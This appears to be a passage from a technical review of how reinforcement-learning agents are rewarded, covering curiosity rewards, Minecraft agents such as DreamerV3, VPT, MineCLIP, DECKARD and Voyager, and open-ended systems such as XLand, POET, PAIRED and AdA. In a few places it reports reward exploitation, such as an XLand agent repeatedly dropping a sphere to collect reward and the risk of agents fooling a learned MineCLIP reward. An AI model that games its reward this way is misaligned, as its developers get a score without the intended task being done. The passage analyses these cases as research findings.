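Simple curiosity rewards often did as well as elaborate ones. The researchers measured how much pretraining raised an agent's score, as a percentage of the score of an agent fully trained on the task, and averaged the results over nine settings. Plain prediction error gained 17.7%, compared with 12.8% for the intrinsic curiosity module, which learns its own features. Ensemble disagreement gained 19.8%, while two more complicated ensemble methods gained 18.0% and 10.7%. An extra component did help random network distillation, which gained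 20.1% alone and 23.8% as part of Never Give Up. Curiosity rewards led overall, but an entropy reward called Proto-RL gained 25.8%, more than any of these methods. The tests did not include a noisy television, which would probably have hurt plain prediction error.

The researchers suggest that Never Give Up did well in Craftax because its episodic memory complements the world model's memory. This explanation is uncertain because the episodic memory covered only the current sequence of 15 steps during imagined practice. The actor could not have used it to recognize a place it had visited much earlier in the game.

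Competency rewards did particularly badly when the agents learned from images. The researchers suspect that it becomes too hard to estimate how strongly actions and outcomes are related. Several of these rewards were also simplified versions of the originals, and the world model had no information about which skill the agent was using. The results therefore show that control is difficult to reward, but not that rewarding it is a bad idea.

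More imagined practice could not replace new experience. In Craftax, raising the number of practice updates from 5,000 to 50,000 improved zero-shot scores but made the agents worse at learning from the game afterwards. With 500,000 updates, zero-shot scores stopped improving and later learning got even worse. The researchers think the policy became too committed to the familiar situations that the model could predict. Curiosity also fell short in a simulated kitchen, where none of the 24 rewards produced a model good enough for opening the hinged cabinet.

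### Curiosity in brain-inspired agents

The same group had already used a novelty reward to model an animal, the larval zebrafish, in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (Keller, Tornell and colleagues, 2025). Larval zebrafish stop swimming for a while when swimming gets them nowhere. Experimenters can produce this behaviour by holding a fish's head still in front of a moving pattern, so that swimming doesn't change what the fish sees. An earlier study found that some neurons signal failed attempts to swim. Astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal brain cell, accumulate these signals until they trigger a pause.

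Keller and colleagues put a simulated fish in the same situation. Its reward compares two world models. One learned in normal water, where swimming moves the fish, and then stayed fixed. The other keeps learning in the new situation. The reward is

r = |ε̂ − ε|

where ε is the mismatch between the two models' predictions and ε̂ is a running average of recent mismatches. Suppose the average is 0.1. When the fish swims, the fixed model predicts movement that doesn't happen, so the mismatch might rise to 0.9 and the reward to 0.8. If the fish keeps swimming, the average also approaches 0.9 and the reward fades. Resting then brings the mismatch close to zero, and the reward rises again. The fish can keep earning reward by alternating between effort and rest. A separate penalty discourages effort.

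The researchers compared this reward with the intrinsic curiosity module, random network distillation, ensemble disagreement and learning progress. With those rewards, the simulated fish eventually settled into constant swimming or constant rest, but with the new one it kept switching between them, as real zebrafish do. The researchers also matched each recorded brain cell to the most similar unit in the agent's network, and found that the network captured nearly all the explainable variation in neuron and astrocyte activity across the whole brain.

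Sensorimotor AI's *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)* (2026), an account of a talk by the lead researcher, endorses this two-part standard that a model should match both an animal's behaviour and its brain activity, since neither is enough alone. Even so, the result is better evidence about one circuit than about curiosity in general. Keller and colleagues designed the reward around this behaviour, and its running average does much the same job as the astrocytes. The fixed world model also came from training with a task reward, which the fish earned for regaining its position and then resting. Unlike Dreamer, the fish uses its world models only to supply the reward, not to plan or practise inside them.

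This brain-inspired agent received a reward for novelty and a penalty for effort. It received no social rewards, which a lone fish did not need.

A robot that learns language is a slightly better test of Byrnes's forecast. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) trained simulated robots to follow commands such as "push red cube". According to *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, an article from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), the robot earns an external reward for completing the task and an internal one for actions that make it revise its beliefs. Although one voice gives the robot commands and another describes what it is doing, neither reward is for pleasing or helping anyone.

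These projects use both a task score and curiosity, the combination Byrnes predicts. But they are small projects meant to explain how animals and children learn. Their developers were not competing to build the most capable agent, so they may have had different reasons for their choices.

### Do people explore like curious agents?

If people explore by seeking something like an intrinsic reward, measuring how they play could help developers choose one for agents. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) compared people with agents in Breakout, Seaquest, Montezuma's Revenge and a Minecraft tree-chopping task. Some agents had trained on task reward, some on curiosity and some on both, while others acted at random or did nothing.

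The researchers reduced each screen to 8 × 8 pixels with four levels of brightness. They then measured how far the screens an agent reached overlapped with those people reached:

similarity = screens both reached / screens either reached

If the people and the agent each reached 100 different screens and had 50 in common, the similarity would be 50/150, or about 0.33. The table shows how strongly this similarity and the task reward each correlated with other measures of the agents' play, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

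| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| State entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Agents that reached a wide variety of screens were more like people than agents that merely scored well. In the Atari games, the agents most similar to people had trained on both task reward and curiosity. But these correlations don't show what motivated the people. They also include agents that did nothing, which scored lowest on every measure and so probably made the correlations stronger. The similarity measure ignores actions, so two players who reached the same screens for different reasons could still count as similar.

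Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, studied people's motives more directly. They let adults and children play Crafter, the game Craftax is based on, for up to 20 minutes without a score or an assigned goal. They compared the players with agents trained for a million steps on an entropy reward, an information-gain reward or a task reward tailored to the game.

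Adults explored better than the agents with intrinsic rewards on all five of the study's measures, including the number of achievements and the share of the map visited, though they had the advantage of already knowing something about trees, tools and food. The agent with the tailored task reward also beat the intrinsically motivated agents on most measures. It matched the adults on the average number of achievements per game, which was close to what its reward measured. Its results, like Dreamer's higher scores in the Plan2Explore tests, suggest that curiosity is a poor substitute for a good task reward when developers can write one.

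The human players with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements. Information gain had no such relationship, although it had correlated strongly with human similarity in the study by Matusch and colleagues. They estimated how much an agent learned over its whole lifetime, while Lidayan and colleagues used the average gain per action. A Crafter player can keep that average high by trying actions that have no effect, as long as the combinations are new.

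Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that agents should seek novelty early on and control later. This would change Byrnes's picture, since the reward that replaced curiosity might be another intrinsic reward. The poor results of competency rewards in Craftax suggest that developers would have trouble building such a reward. Alternatively, an agent that can set its own goals in language might need less help from its reward function. The children's play offers some preliminary evidence for this, since those who more often told themselves what they wanted to do, such as "I need to mine some stuff", tended to explore better.

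### When does curiosity pay?

A curiosity reward is most useful when task rewards are rare, when no human data shows how to find them and when the developers don't yet know which tasks the agent will have to do. An AGI that started with no knowledge and had to do whatever its owners later asked would meet all three conditions. Its developers would have a practical reason to reward curiosity, even if they didn't care about imitating the brain. They would have less reason to do so if they started with a model trained on human text or video.

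A curiosity reward would also be fairly easy to try. Plan2Explore's reward needs only five small networks on top of the world model, so developers under pressure could add something similar and keep it if performance improved. They might have less incentive to remove it afterwards. Plan2Explore's reward disappears once the networks agree about the whole environment, but an AGI in the real world might never run out of things to learn. Developers who wanted the AGI to stop valuing novelty for its own sake would probably have to remove the reward deliberately.

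## What are Minecraft agents rewarded for?

Unlike Atari games, Minecraft has no score that developers can use as a reward. Players roam a world of blocks, gather materials, craft tools and build whatever they like. Many never fight the final boss, a dragon. Researchers who train an agent to play therefore have to decide what to reward, as the developers of a brain-like AGI would.

### Why Minecraft became a test

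Minecraft has no fixed reward or storyline, which *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives as a reason to use it for research on general agents. Researchers have mostly set agents the narrower goal of obtaining a diamond or a diamond pickaxe. This takes many steps, starting with hitting a tree to get logs. The player turns the logs into planks, and the planks into sticks and a crafting table. With these the player can make a wooden pickaxe, which can mine the cobblestone for a stone pickaxe and a furnace. The stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, the furnace smelts the ore into ingots, and an iron pickaxe made from the ingots can mine diamonds. Each game takes place in a new random world, so an agent can't memorise a route.

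Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, found that skilled players needed a median of 50 seconds to make a crafting table and more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to make a diamond pickaxe. An agent that presses keys at random would almost never manage even the first task, breaking a log. Doing this by hand requires attacking the same tree for 60 consecutive time steps, so an agent that attacks half the time has a (1/2)⁶⁰ chance of succeeding, or about one in a billion billion.

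Agents can also fail to learn much simpler Minecraft tasks if they start with the hardest version. In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017), the agent had to reach a target in a row of four rooms separated by lava and walls. It made no progress when it trained only on this task, but learned it after practising with one, two and three rooms.

### DreamerV3's twelve milestones

MineRL, a research platform built on Minecraft, hosted diamond-finding competitions from 2019 to 2021. DreamerV3 used a version of their reward. In each episode, the agent earned +1 the first time it obtained each of 12 items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. Further copies earned nothing, even though the agent needed several of some items to make the next item. Hafner and colleagues rewarded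 every item equally, instead of giving more for valuable items, to make the return easy to interpret.

The agent also received a reward of −0.01 for each heart of health it lost and +0.01 for each heart it recovered. The penalty is a weak version of pain, one of Byrnes's Category B drives. Hafner and colleagues did not investigate whether these health rewards helped.

Suppose the agent obtains everything up to the iron pickaxe, loses six hearts to a zombie and recovers four before time runs out. Its rewards add up to:

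11 × 1 − 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.01 = 10.98

With a diamond, the total would be 11.98. A player starts with ten hearts and can't have more, so the health rewards always add up to between −0.1 and 0. An agent that dies loses at most a tenth of the reward for its first log, plus the rewards for any milestones it would have reached later.

Researchers use this sum to score an episode, but the agent maximises the discounted return. With a discount factor of 0.997 and 20 steps per second, a reward 50 seconds away counts for only about 5% of its value. Baker and colleagues note that people often need more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. At that distance, the diamond would count for less than a trillionth of its value. DreamerV3 needs fewer steps because the researchers let it break blocks faster, but a distant diamond still has almost no influence on its early choices.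 The milestones guide it there one item at a time, which means the reward function already contains much of the plan.

The original environment also often withheld the reward from successful agents, because it ended the episode when the player broke diamond ore, before the diamond reached the inventory. Hafner and colleagues removed this rule, so episodes lasted until the player died or 30 minutes had passed.

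All ten training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, but at the end of training the agents obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. Their average return was 9.1, which corresponds to about nine of the twelve milestones. Three model-free agents trained on the same reward averaged 7.1, 6.3 and 5.1, and none found a diamond. The milestone rewards were therefore enough to reach a diamond without a curiosity reward, but only with a good learning algorithm. DreamerV3 had failed on Atari games that lack such intermediate rewards.

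### A bonus for new items

OpenAI had tried a more ambitious task, called "Simon Says", two years earlier. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues trained an agent to obtain any of 107 items on request. The agent earned +1 for obtaining the requested item within five minutes. When the researchers chose the requests at random, it learned to obtain only 17 of the items at least 5% of the time.

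One problem was that the agent earned nothing for a useful discovery at the wrong moment. If it made its first furnace when the request was for a torch, it had no reason to make another. The researchers therefore added a bonus for every item on the list, whatever the request:

bonus = c × 0.5ᴺ for the Nth copy of an item

With c = 0.05, the first log in an episode earned 0.025 and the second 0.0125. The agent received the bonus only if it held more copies of the item than at any earlier point in the episode, so it could not earn reward by dropping a log and picking it up again. The bonus raised the number of items learned from 17 to 43.

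But the bonus could also distract the agent from a difficult request, because it might earn more by collecting easy items again. The researchers therefore removed an item from the bonus once the agent could obtain it on request more than 10% of the time, and restored it if the success rate fell. This let them raise c to 0.5 without encouraging the agent to collect familiar items, and it learned about 70 items.

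Finally, they stopped choosing requests at random and favoured items on which the agent's success rate was changing. They kept two running averages of the success rate for each item, one that responded quickly to new results and one that responded slowly, and calculated:

learning progress = |f(p_fast) − f(p_slow)|

f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

The function f gives more weight to changes at low success rates. An increase from 10% to 20% counts as about 0.19, but one from 60% to 70% counts as 0.02. This directs practice towards items the agent has just begun to learn.

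The success rate alone would be a poor guide to which tasks an agent should practise. For example, an agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens in 20% of games, its success rate can't exceed 20%, however well it plays. A curriculum that favours tasks of medium difficulty might keep including this task after the agent had nothing left to learn from it.

With requests based on learning progress, the agent learned to obtain 82 items, including a few made of diamond. The formula counts declines as well as improvements. When the researchers counted only improvements, the agent still reached 79 items but went through cycles of forgetting. It would practise collecting saplings and other things on the surface, forget how to mine, and later have to relearn it.

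Each version had only one full run, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors. But the improvements from 17 to 43 to 70 items are large, and Kanitscheider and colleagues report that runs varied little, so the results are good evidence that rewarding new items helped.

Schmidhuber and Oudeyer proposed curiosity rewards for learning progress. Here, learning progress determined which item the agent had to fetch, but the agent earned nothing for improving. The bonus was a reward, and it resembled curiosity because it favoured items that were new in the episode or that the agent had not yet mastered. However, it covered only items that people had listed, so an agent that discovered an unusual cave would earn nothing unless the cave contained a listed item.

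### VPT: imitation first, then items

A year later, another OpenAI team with several of the same members used human video instead of a bonus for new items. They wanted an agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes using an ordinary mouse and keyboard, without the ready-made crafting commands that DreamerV3 and the 2021 agent had.

Online Minecraft videos rarely show which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues paid contractors to play while software recorded their actions, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a model that infers an action from the frames before and after it. They then used this model to label about 70,000 hours of online video and trained a policy to imitate the players. The resulting agent could chop down trees, swim and hunt, but it made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors.

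The researchers next trained the policy on videos of people starting new games, then used reinforcement learning to improve it. They wrote the reward by working backwards from the diamond pickaxe and estimating how many of each item a person might gather along the way. The table compares some of the rewards with DreamerV3's.

| Item | DreamerV3, first copy | VPT, each copy | VPT, copies rewarded |
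|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1/8 | 8 |
| Planks | 1 | 1/20 | 20 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | 0 | 2/5 | 5 |
| Iron ingot | 1 | 4/3 | 3 |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Diamond | 1 | 8/3 | No limit |
| Diamond pickaxe | 0 | 8 | No limit |

Items later in the chain belong to higher tiers, with base rewards of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The researchers divided each base reward by the number of copies a player was likely to need. Twenty planks earn 1 in total, the same as a single crafting table, so the agent has little incentive to keep making planks. An agent that collects the full quota of every other item, plus three diamonds and one diamond pickaxe, earns 40.

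Some of these choices reflected how people play more than what helped the agent. The researchers rewarded coal because it is a good fuel, and torches because they improve visibility and keep enemies away. The agent got these rewards whether or not it used the items, and it rarely placed its torches or burned coal to smelt iron.

The reward could also mislead the agent. After making a wooden pickaxe, the fastest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind. But the agent needs a crafting table to make a stone pickaxe, so leaving it behind makes the next reward harder to get. The researchers described the reward as sparse and sometimes deceptive, even though it covered every step of the chain.

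To keep the agent from losing what it had learned from people, they added a penalty for moving away from the imitated policy:

penalty = ρ × KL(π_human, π)

The penalty's weight, ρ, started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after each round of training, reaching roughly 0.027 after about 4,000 rounds. As it shrank, the agent became freer to depart from human habits if this earned more reward. The penalty replaced the usual entropy bonus, as Dreamer 4's penalty later did. Baker and colleagues assumed that human habits were much more likely than random actions to lead somewhere new.

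An agent that started from scratch earned almost no reward. Without the penalty, the imitation-trained agent ended up obtaining only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, which it could already do before reinforcement learning. The researchers think it forgot skills such as smelting before it could earn any reward from them. With the penalty, it made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found a diamond in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The rates for human players with the same goal were 57%, 15% and 12%.

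The two OpenAI projects used different tasks and controls, so we can't directly compare their results. But OpenAI had found a curiosity-like bonus useful in the earlier project and still left it out of the later one, once it had enough human video. Dreamer 4 later used the same general approach, but practised in a world model instead of the game.

### MineCLIP: a reward learned from video

Human video can also supply the reward itself. The MineDojo project defined about 3,000 tasks, and half of them, such as building a haunted house, had no simple test of success. Writing a detailed reward for each would have taken too much work, so Fan and colleagues trained a model called MineCLIP on human video to judge how well a short video matches a description.

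MineDojo trained a model called MineCLIP on 640,000 short clips from narrated YouTube videos, each paired with what the player was saying at the time. MineCLIP learned to score matching clips and words higher than mismatched ones. During reinforcement learning, it scored how well the agent's last 16 frames matched the text of the task, and the agent received that score as a reward. If the task was to milk a cow, the agent could earn more reward as its view came to resemble videos of people milking cows, well before it had any milk.

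For tasks with a clear test of success, the researchers added a reward for passing it. The table shows the success rates of agents given this combined reward, a detailed handwritten reward, or a reward only for success.

| Task | MineCLIP and success | Handwritten reward | Success only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 62.8% | 0% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 52.3% | 0% |
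| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 41.9% | 0.3% |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% | 87.5% | 47.8% |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3% | 49.8% | 8.8% |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Fight an Enderman | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |

MineCLIP clearly worked better than rewarding success alone. Fan and colleagues consider it comparable to the handwritten rewards because a statistical test found no significant difference. This is weak evidence that the two are equal, since there were only eight tasks and results varied widely between training runs. The handwritten rewards averaged 45%, compared with 37% for MineCLIP, and did much better on both sheep tasks.

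The quality of the learned reward mattered a great deal. When the researchers replaced MineCLIP with the original CLIP, an image-and-text model that had not trained on their Minecraft videos, the agents failed all of these tasks. They did worse than agents with no such guidance, probably because Minecraft's creatures look nothing like real ones, which made the scores misleading.

On creative tasks such as digging a hole or laying a carpet, MineCLIP's score was the only reward. The agents succeeded more than 90% of the time on these two tasks, but MineCLIP was also used to determine which attempts counted as successes. The researchers checked its classifications against 100 successes and 100 failures that people had selected for each task, and they matched almost perfectly. This test doesn't rule out that an agent trained to raise the score could find a view that scores well without doing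 the task.

### DECKARD: guessing the recipes

*Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?* (Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2023) combined VPT and MineCLIP with Codex, an OpenAI language model. Its agent, DECKARD, starts with a chart of which items are needed to make which others, which Codex wrote from its general knowledge. The chart had the right ingredients for 66% of 391 items, and for 81% of the 37 items in the chain of tools.

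DECKARD picks an item that it has never made but that should be within reach according to the chart. If it has a particular goal, it considers only items on the predicted path to that goal. It then tries to obtain the chosen item and corrects the chart if the recipe was wrong. The agent counts its attempts, and if it has repeatedly failed to reach each candidate, it explores from anywhere in the part of the chart it has confirmed. Unlike a visit-count bonus, these counts only help choose what to try next and don't add to the agent's reward.

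For each item that it has to gather from the world, DECKARD trains a small add-on to the VPT policy. The add-on receives +1 for obtaining the item, plus a reward from MineCLIP:

r = 0.005 × max(0, average score − 21)

The average covers the last 50 steps, and the agent receives this reward only when MineCLIP's score reaches a new high for the episode. If the average rises to 25 when the score reaches a new high, the agent earns 0.02. If the score then drops and returns to the same level, the agent earns nothing more. Without the requirement for a new high, an agent could keep collecting reward by standing in front of a tree, much as a curiosity-driven agent can by watching a noisy television.

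DECKARD learned to make a stone pickaxe after 2.6 million steps, compared with 32 million for a version without Codex's chart. The chart reduced training mostly by letting DECKARD train add-ons only for the gathered items it expected to need. The version without the chart trained add-ons for an average of fifteen different items before it could make a stone pickaxe. The chart still helped when Nottingham and colleagues deliberately added errors to it.

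### Voyager: a drive in the prompt

Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) explores Minecraft without any numerical reward. It uses GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, without changing the model's weights.

In Voyager, one copy of GPT-4 proposes tasks. Its prompt describes the agent's surroundings, possessions, health and past results, and includes the line "My ultimate goal is to discover as many diverse things as possible" and an instruction to avoid tasks that are still too hard. GPT-4 then writes a program to carry out the task, runs it in the game and revises it to fix errors. Another copy checks whether the task is complete and, if not, suggests what to change. If the program works, Voyager saves it in a library for use in later programs. After four failed rounds, it moves on to another task.

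Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. It also made a diamond tool in one of its three runs, which none of the others did. Voyager's task was easier than VPT's because its programs could call ready-made commands for moving, mining and crafting, and it received text descriptions of the world instead of images.

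Wang and colleagues removed parts of Voyager to find out which ones mattered. Replacing GPT-4's proposed tasks with random ones reduced the number of items Voyager discovered by 93%. A fixed list of tasks written by hand also did worse than GPT-4's proposals. Removing the check for success reduced the number of items by 73%, because this check determines whether the agent tries again or moves on. The tests show that Voyager needs tasks of suitable difficulty in a sensible order, but the researchers did not separately test the instruction to seek diverse discoveries.

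The instruction to explore is therefore in Voyager's prompt. Wang and colleagues compare it to novelty search, a method that favours new behaviour over progress towards a fixed goal. But Voyager isn't trained with a curiosity reward, which would make exploratory actions more likely after they led to something new. The success check resembles a reward in that it determines which programs Voyager keeps, but Voyager does not add up the results or learn to maximise them.

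This arrangement works because GPT-4 learned a lot about Minecraft from text people had written. It can suggest looking for iron before the agent has found any, whereas an agent that starts from scratch has to come across some first. Voyager fits Byrnes's view that a knowledgeable agent can explore without a curiosity drive, but it offers little evidence about how an agent without that knowledge would start exploring. GPT-4's knowledge is also imperfect. It sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which doesn't exist in the game, and the success check once failed to recognise spider string as proof that the agent had killed a spider.

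### What recent agents maximise

The leading agents of 2025 used numerical rewards again while still learning from human data. They include Dreamer 4 and SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent that plays many 3D games. SIMA 2 first learns from human play, then practises tasks that Gemini models propose and score. Voyager similarly relied on a language model to propose tasks and judge the results, but SIMA 2 is also trained on the scores.

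The Minecraft agents support the part of Byrnes's forecast about task rewards better than the part about curiosity. Most of their developers rewarded items or completed tasks, but only the 2021 OpenAI agent had a reward much like curiosity. The others relied on milestones, human video or a language model's knowledge to guide their exploration.

The agents played alone, and none of the Minecraft rewards described here depended on how another player fared. The game has villagers and animals, but the developers did not reward the agents for treating them well. After VPT trained on recordings of people building houses, it raided villages and hunted animals more often, so copying people does not necessarily make an agent gentler.

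## What do open-ended learning systems reward?

Open-ended learning systems keep generating new tasks for their agents, and sometimes new worlds. Most reward the agent only for completing the task it gets, and build the search for novelty into the process that makes or selects tasks. OpenAI's 2021 Minecraft agent had a more limited version of this division. It earned reward for fetching items, while a separate curriculum chose which items to request.

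### XLand: one rule for many goals

XLand is a 3D world of ramps, coloured floors and movable objects that DeepMind built to train agents on a huge variety of games. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, generate each task by combining a landscape, a goal for every player and a set of policies for the other players. A goal is a logical formula about simple relations, such as whether a player is near, seeing or holding something. It can offer several options, and each option can require several relations to be true at once:

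goal = (hold purple sphere AND near yellow sphere) OR (black cube on blue floor)

The agent earns 1 at every step in which at least one option is true, and 0 otherwise. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. Standing near the yellow sphere with empty hands earns nothing, because the first option also requires the purple sphere. If the agent gets the black cube onto the blue floor after 300 steps and leaves it there, it earns 600 points before discounting. The researchers wrote this rule once and generated the formulas automatically. About 200 basic relations, combined into goals of up to three options with three relations each, give more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

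Some of these games reward one player for hindering another. Hide and seek takes only two short formulas:

seeker's goal = see(me, opponent)

hider's goal = NOT see(opponent, me)

Whether two players are rivals depends on which reward formulas the system pairs. If the seeker has the hider in view for 350 of the 900 steps, the seeker earns 350 points and the hider earns 550, so each step gives a point to only one of them. But the hider's formula doesn't include the seeker's reward. If the other player's goal were to pick up a cube, the hider would still earn points by staying out of sight, without reducing the other player's reward.

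Stooke and colleagues measure this rivalry by listing every combination of true and false relations:

competitiveness = combinations that reward some players but not all / combinations that reward at least one

Suppose one player has to hold a yellow sphere and the other has to stand near a yellow pyramid. Three of the four possible outcomes reward at least one player, and two of those three reward only one, so the game's competitiveness is 2/3. Hide and seek has a competitiveness of 1, and a game in which both players have the same goal has a competitiveness of 0. The researchers spread their games over the whole range.

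### How XLand selects tasks

Most randomly generated tasks are too hard or too easy to teach the agent much. Before using a task for training, the system has the agent attempt it ten times and compares the results with those of a player that acts at random. In an example from Stooke and colleagues, a task qualifies if the random player averages less than 5 points, the agent beats it by more than 2 points every time, and the agent never scores above 450.

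The best thresholds change as the agent improves, so the researchers trained a population of agents with different thresholds. They periodically compared the agents on a separate set of tasks. If one agent did at least as well as another on every measure and better on at least one, a copy of it with slightly altered thresholds replaced the weaker agent. This selection also shapes behaviour, but it isn't a reward, because an individual agent never learns to seek it.

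Training ran for five generations. Each new generation started by imitating the previous generation's best agent, and earlier winners joined the pool of opponents.

The first two generations had a different reward, called self reward-play:

r = |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|

Here rₜ is the ordinary reward at the current step and rₜ₋₁ is the ordinary reward at the previous step. Under self reward-play, an agent whose goal is to hold the purple sphere earns 1 each time it picks the sphere up or puts it down. With the ordinary reward, an agent that has reached its goal risks losing points if it touches anything, and it can't check whether it has lost any because XLand doesn't show agents their reward. Self reward-play gives the agent a reason to keep changing things.

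XLand is therefore an exception to the usual division, since its developers gave the agent an exploration reward and also put a filter in the task generator. Self reward-play differs somewhat from curiosity, because the agent gets as much reward for the hundredth flip as for the first. The reward also depends on the assigned goal, so the agent gets nothing for discovering something unrelated to it.

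Early in training, after 16 billion steps, the agent trained with the full method earned some reward on 84% of test tasks. Without self reward-play and the task filter, the agent learned no meaningful policy. The table shows how the results changed after the researchers returned to the ordinary reward.

| Measure on held-out tasks | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
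| Normalised score, 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Normalised score, median | 79% | 112% |

The normalised score compares the agent with the best mixture of earlier agents for the same goal, so it can exceed 100%. The 10th percentile shows how the agent does on its weaker tasks. In the remaining 5% of tasks, the goal was impossible, for example because it required making an unwilling opponent hold an object. Task selection also mattered in later generations, where removing the filter cut the 10th-percentile score by about 65%, compared with about 20% for removing the population.

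The agents also did well on 42 tasks that the researchers designed by hand and kept out of the training set, including hide and seek and capture the flag. They averaged 585 points out of a possible 900. In one of these tasks, the agent earned reward while a sphere was neither in its hands nor on the floor at the bottom of a slope. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted the sphere and dropped it, earning reward while it fell. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body.

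Some of the agents' behaviour looked like curiosity, although no term in the reward favoured experimenting. One agent that had to get three cubes into a particular arrangement shuffled them and inspected the result for most of a minute until the arrangement was right, then stopped. The reward also had no term for avoiding conflict, but over training agents became more likely to choose an object that the other player didn't need, even though this didn't raise their own score on average in that game. Stooke and colleagues attribute this change to the mix of games the agents trained on.

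### What should a task generator maximise?

XLand's filter rejects bad tasks but doesn't rank the good ones. Other systems give every candidate task a score, and some of these scores closely resemble curiosity rewards.

Wang, Lehman and Clune (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, trained simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses that the system itself invented. Each walker earns reward for moving forward without falling. POET makes new courses by altering existing ones, discards those that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and favours the ones least like any earlier course:

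novelty = average distance to the most similar earlier courses

Suppose we describe each course by the height of its stumps and the width of its gaps. If a new course is (1, 4) and the two most similar earlier ones are (1, 1) and (1, 2), the distances are 3 and 2, and the novelty is their average, 2.5. State-entropy methods use much the same calculation to reward an agent for reaching unusual states. In POET, novelty only affects which courses exist, and a walker gets no extra reward for being on an unusual one.

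POET also moves walkers between courses, so a skill learned on one can help on another. It solved courses that walkers could not learn by training on them directly or on a sequence of courses leading straight to them. A weakness of its novelty score is that somebody has to choose the numbers that describe a course. The follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), compares courses by how the existing walkers rank on them. A new course counts as different if walkers that did badly on earlier courses rank highly on it.

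Novelty alone can favour courses that are strange but teach nothing. Another approach scores a task by the agent's regret, which is how much better it could have done:

regret = best possible return − agent's return

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced PAIRED, in which one network builds environments and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve them. The network is rewarded for regret, which is the best possible return minus the protagonist's return. The best possible return is usually unknown, so PAIRED uses the antagonist's return in its place. If both agents earn 0.9 in an easy maze, the regret is 0. If the antagonist earns 0.8 in a harder maze and the protagonist earns 0.3, the regret is 0.5. A maze with no exit gives both agents 0, so the regret is again 0. If the network were rewarded simply for the protagonist's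 failure, it would learn to build mazes with no exit.

In PAIRED, regret is itself a reward, because the environment-building network learns to maximise it. The protagonist still learns to reach the exit. PAIRED can't distinguish a solvable maze that defeats both agents from an impossible one, because both mazes get the same score. Even so, its agents learned more complex behaviour than those trained with earlier methods, and did better in new environments.

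### AdA: learning to experiment

DeepMind combined regret with a larger version of XLand in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). The agent, AdA, again earned reward only while its goal was satisfied, but the new tasks had hidden rules it had to work out. For example, the goal might be to hold a purple cube in a world that starts with none. Bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube could turn the two into a purple cube, while another combination could destroy an object the agent needs.

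AdA got several trials at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after every trial, but the agent kept its memory. If AdA wasted the sphere on a wrong combination in the first trial, it could remember this and try something else in the second. The neural network's weights stayed fixed during testing, so any improvement had to come from memory. Unlike the original XLand agents, AdA also received its previous reward as an input, so it could tell when an experiment had worked.

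To choose training tasks, the system kept an archive of those with the highest estimated regret. A newly sampled task replaced the lowest-scoring task in the archive if its own score was higher. The researchers used only the regret score from the last trial because they wanted tasks that were still difficult after the agent had a chance to adapt.

The candidate methods for estimating regret included measuring errors in the agent's value predictions and errors in its learned model of the environment. Curious agents are rewarded for the second kind of error, but here it was a possible way to choose what the agent should practise next.

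With more trials, AdA improved on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. The researchers then compared it with people on 30 hand-designed tasks. AdA's median score rose about as steeply across trials as the human players' did, and sometimes more steeply. The comparison of absolute scores is less reliable because the human players reported lag. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. AdA solved some that people could not, probably because people found the controls difficult.

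Selecting tasks by regret worked much better than sampling them at random. It also beat a simpler difficulty filter, particularly when the agent had many trials. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents of the same size trained on a pool of 200 million.

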